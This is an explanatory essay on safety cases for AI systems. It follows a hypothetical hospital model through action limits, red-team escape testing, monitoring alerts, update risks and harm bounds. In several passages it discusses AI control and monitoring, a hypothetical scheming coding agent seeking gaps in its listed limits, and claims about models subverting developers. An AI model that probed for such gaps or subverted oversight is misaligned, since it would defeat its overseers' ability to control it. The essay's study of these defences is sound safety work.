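Limiting the model's actions answers the objection better than lengthening the list of blocked routes. If the model has no connection back to the original records, every attempt it makes to alter them fails for the same reason. The objection still applies to this barrier, because its designers may have overlooked a connection.

Developers can look for such gaps themselves. OpenAI directs teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it as evidence for a safety method if a well-motivated red team, playing the part of an attacker, fails to break it. That evidence depends on the attackers' ability, so it provides little reassurance if the next model is much better at finding gaps than the models on the red team.

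It also helps to treat an unexplained alert as dangerous until staff can show otherwise, which reverses the closed-world rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a policy at OpenAI, which aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system can therefore still act for up to an hour before the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

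### New versions and new uses

A safety case concerns a system in a particular setting, and both can change. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that might care for people in a retirement home or work in a factory, with different hazards in each. Their pattern for a safety case includes the claim that the relevant scenarios are "completely and correctly identified". They also require a separate analysis of what happens when the system leaves its intended setting.

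Updates are another problem. At a workshop described by Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*, engineers noted that remote software updates can improve an autonomous system but also bring new risks. They called for rigorous automated tests and continuous checking. For the hospital, the work depends on which argument it used:

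| Argument | New version of the model | Access to email |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Test again | Test again with email |
| Limits on actions | Check that the new version cannot break the barrier | Check that email opens no route to the records |
| Proof | Nothing, if the proof covers every possible output | Add email to the world model |
| Testing | Start a new count | Start a new count |

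An argument that holds for any output can still apply to a new version of the model, whereas the other arguments need new evidence for each version. Being able to reuse the argument is a considerable practical advantage when companies release models every few months.

Engineers have also proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software helps update the argument as new evidence arrives. The software can warn that a premise has failed only if someone has linked that premise to something it monitors. Responsibility can also be unclear. *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers companies that develop the most advanced models but not those that build products on them. A developer with an excellent safety case for a model might not know that a hospital has just given the model access to email.

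### Losses without a damaged state

Engineers can describe the fuel tank's damaging state, which is fuel above the brim, but some harms from AI appear only in the sum of many decisions. Suppose the hospital's model refers slightly fewer patients from one neighbourhood to specialists, and some patients die of diseases that a specialist would have caught. A doctor could defend each decision, and there is no single moment when a barrier should have stopped the model.

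Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, sees a difficulty at an earlier stage. Engineers normally begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If they draw it too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for things they cannot control. The hospital's engineers would have to decide whether the boundary should include the doctors' growing reliance on the model. Long argues that when the system is a highly capable AI, such choices directly raise unsolved scientific problems.

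The hospital can still look for harm that nobody has described. It could use the model in half its wards, chosen at random, and compare deaths and readmissions with the other half. This can reveal harm whatever its cause, but only if the harm is large enough. With 10,000 patients in each half and a usual death rate of 2%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 40 deaths, so the comparison could miss a few dozen deaths caused by the model.

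### Nothing like stored energy

A tank that holds 20,000 litres cannot spill 30,000 unless someone adds more, so engineers can decide how large to build the bund. No comparable physical law limits the harm an AI system can do. A short message from a model might be harmless, or it might contain the missing step in making a weapon.

Engineers can create an artificial limit for some actions:

harm ≤ actions per hour × hours until someone stops the system × worst harm per action.

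Suppose the hospital lets the assistant cancel appointments, but a separate program allows only ten cancellations an hour and staff check them every four hours. The assistant can then cancel at most 40 appointments before anyone notices, whatever its reason for cancelling them. This works because the hospital can put a rough limit on the harm from one missed appointment. It doesn't work for messages to the outside world, since a single message could cause a catastrophe.

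OpenAI has suggested limiting the ability of the models themselves. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a proposal from 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improved. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, then

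perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would score 2.

Limiting a general measure such as perplexity might limit abilities nobody has thought to test, as a smaller tank limits every kind of spill. But the relationship between perplexity and harm is only empirical. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do, for example because one has had more training on computer tasks or has better tools. A limit on perplexity could be a useful precaution, but nobody could use it to calculate how much harm a model might do.

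### What AI safety cases can deliver

Few researchers claim that a full safety case for a very powerful model is possible today. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build one for models significantly more advanced than those of the time, because of risks such as loss of control. It expected safety cases to combine experiments, mathematical and conceptual arguments, red-teaming results, and evidence about the company and the setting.

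*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context". The hospital can describe its context fairly well, but this is much harder for a company that offers one model to millions of people for almost any purpose.

The model's ability also matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a coding agent that schemes against its developers with a future superintelligence, and describes the coding agent's routes to harm as "more easily enumerated" and more plausibly controlled. This is sensible, but the list could still be incomplete, and a scheming agent would have reason to look for what was missing.

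The same paper explains how Assurance 2.0 can carry confidence from the individual premises up to the main claim. If the premises have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them are true is at least

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

Suppose the hospital is 99% sure that its permission system refuses every write, 98% sure that no other route exists, and 95% sure that the model cannot break the system. The chance that at least one of these premises is false is then at most 1% + 2% + 5% = 8%, even if the premises tend to fail together. The hospital can be at least 92% sure that the model cannot alter a record only if these three premises together guarantee it, because the sum omits any premise that nobody wrote down.

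Westover is more pessimistic about safety cases in general. He writes that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that companies under pressure to continue will probably get weak cases approved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrived soon. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead.

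These doubts are persuasive against the claim that a dangerous model is safe in general, but less so against narrow claims. An engineer can make a good case that even a very dangerous model cannot alter records on a machine it isn't connected to. Westover's worry about pressure still applies, because a company could present several well-supported narrow claims as if they added up to general safety.

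The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases for training applies only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use. Some of its guidelines would help against unlisted hazards. For instance, OpenAI recommends attacking every service that a model could interact with during training, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically before it leads to harm.

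In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines also have a heading for "residual risk completeness", which shows that OpenAI has recognised that completeness needs separate attention. He still worries about "the enumeration pattern". He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but does not think that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.

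OpenAI's outside assessors may supply some of the missing evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes four claims that Apollo Research will examine. Three are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Each could be true of a model that will attempt subversion next month. The fourth is that people could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If Apollo could establish this for every kind of subversion, OpenAI would have some protection against plans nobody had listed, though it would still need to stop the model in time.

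### Claims that developers can cover

A developer has the best chance of conservative coverage when a claim concerns a definite action, and when something outside the model enforces the limit. The hospital could make several claims of this kind:

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The model cannot alter a record by itself | The permission system refuses every write, no other route exists, and the model cannot break the system |
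| The pump cannot exceed the maximum dose for the patient's weight | The recorded weight is correct, the pump works, and every request goes through the checking program |
| The model cannot cancel more than 40 appointments between checks | The model cannot change the program that counts cancellations, and staff check on time |

The conditions still need evidence, but engineers can inspect a permission system or a pump more easily than they can predict everything a model might compute. Each claim also depends on the system responding safely when the limit takes effect, because refusing to give a dose may cause harm, even if refusing to alter a record usually doesn't.

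The hospital can claim from its sample of 3,000 answers that no more than about 0.1% of the model's answers are dangerous, if the reviewers are reliable and the model, its users and their questions stay much the same. This claim covers harmful advice from unlisted causes, but it is weaker than conservative coverage because it allows for some dangerous answers and holds with only 95% confidence.

None of these arguments supports the claim that the model is safe for whatever people do with it. To make that claim, a developer has to list the uses and the harms, and then argue that nothing important is missing.
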